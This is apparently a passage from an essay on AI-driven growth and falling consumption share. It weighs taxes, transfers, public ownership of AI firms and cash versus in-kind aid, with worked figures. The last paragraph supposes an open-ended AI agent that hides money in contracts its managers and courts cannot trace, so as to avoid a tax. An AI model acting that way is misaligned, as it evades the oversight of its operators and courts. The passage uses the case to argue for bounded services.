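Suppose the packaging company follows every rule described so far when it orders its second cardboard machine. The board gives its purchasing agent signed authority to buy one machine for no more than $2 million, and that authority expires in June. The agent is registered and has no long-term goals. An employee reads the contract carefully and could cancel it, and the company is insured against accidents. If thousands of other firms do the same and reinvest nearly all their profits, the consumption share still falls, even though every service stays bounded. Raising that share requires people to have more money and to spend it on themselves.

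Governments can provide this money through taxes and transfers. A fixed payment would shrink relative to a growing economy, so payments would have to rise with output. In the earlier example, people consumed 100 units a year while firms reinvested the rest. If a government began paying people a third of all output in year 10, and they spent it, consumption would jump from 100 to 952 units that year. Growth would slow from about 29% to 20%, and by year 20 people would consume about 5,900 units a year.

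If the payments had started in year 0, people would consume only 3,834 units in year 20, because firms would have had less time to grow quickly. So there is always an economic argument for waiting another year. But by the time people want the money, they may no longer be able to collect the tax. A government that enacted the tax early, even at a low rate, would at least find out whether it could enforce the law.

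If people receive a larger share of output, firms are also less likely to outbid them for land. People who receive a third of output can compete for farmland, but with only a quarter of one percent they may lose it, even if each of them could afford ten refrigerators.

Taxes slow growth, and firms can avoid them by moving profits or machines abroad. Data centres are harder to move than profits, and their measurable electricity use makes them harder to hide, but a company can build its next one elsewhere. Countries can limit this by cooperating. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, though the United States later negotiated to exempt its own companies from the main rules.

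Public ownership gives people a claim on profits without raising a new tax each year, but that claim helps them only if firms pay the profits out. Suppose the state owns 20% of every AI company, and none of them pays a dividend. It could sell 4% of its holding each year and give the money to citizens, but after twenty years its stake would have fallen to about 9%. To avoid this, the state would have to push for dividends as a shareholder, and with 20% of the votes it would need other shareholders to agree.

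The form of a transfer affects who directs production. If a ministry provides free food, it chooses what farms grow. If it gives people cash instead, they become requesters again. Firms then have to find out what people want, and people can change what the economy produces without needing the government's permission each time. Cash doesn't protect them from services that manipulate their wants, and some goods, such as schools and vaccination, work better when a public body buys them.

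Limits on services still matter for all of these measures, because a tax works only if firms pay it. If a company's AI systems are bounded services, its managers can order them to pay the tax, and a court can order the managers to do so. An open-ended agent that treated the tax as an obstacle to growth might already have moved the money into contracts that neither the managers nor the court could find.
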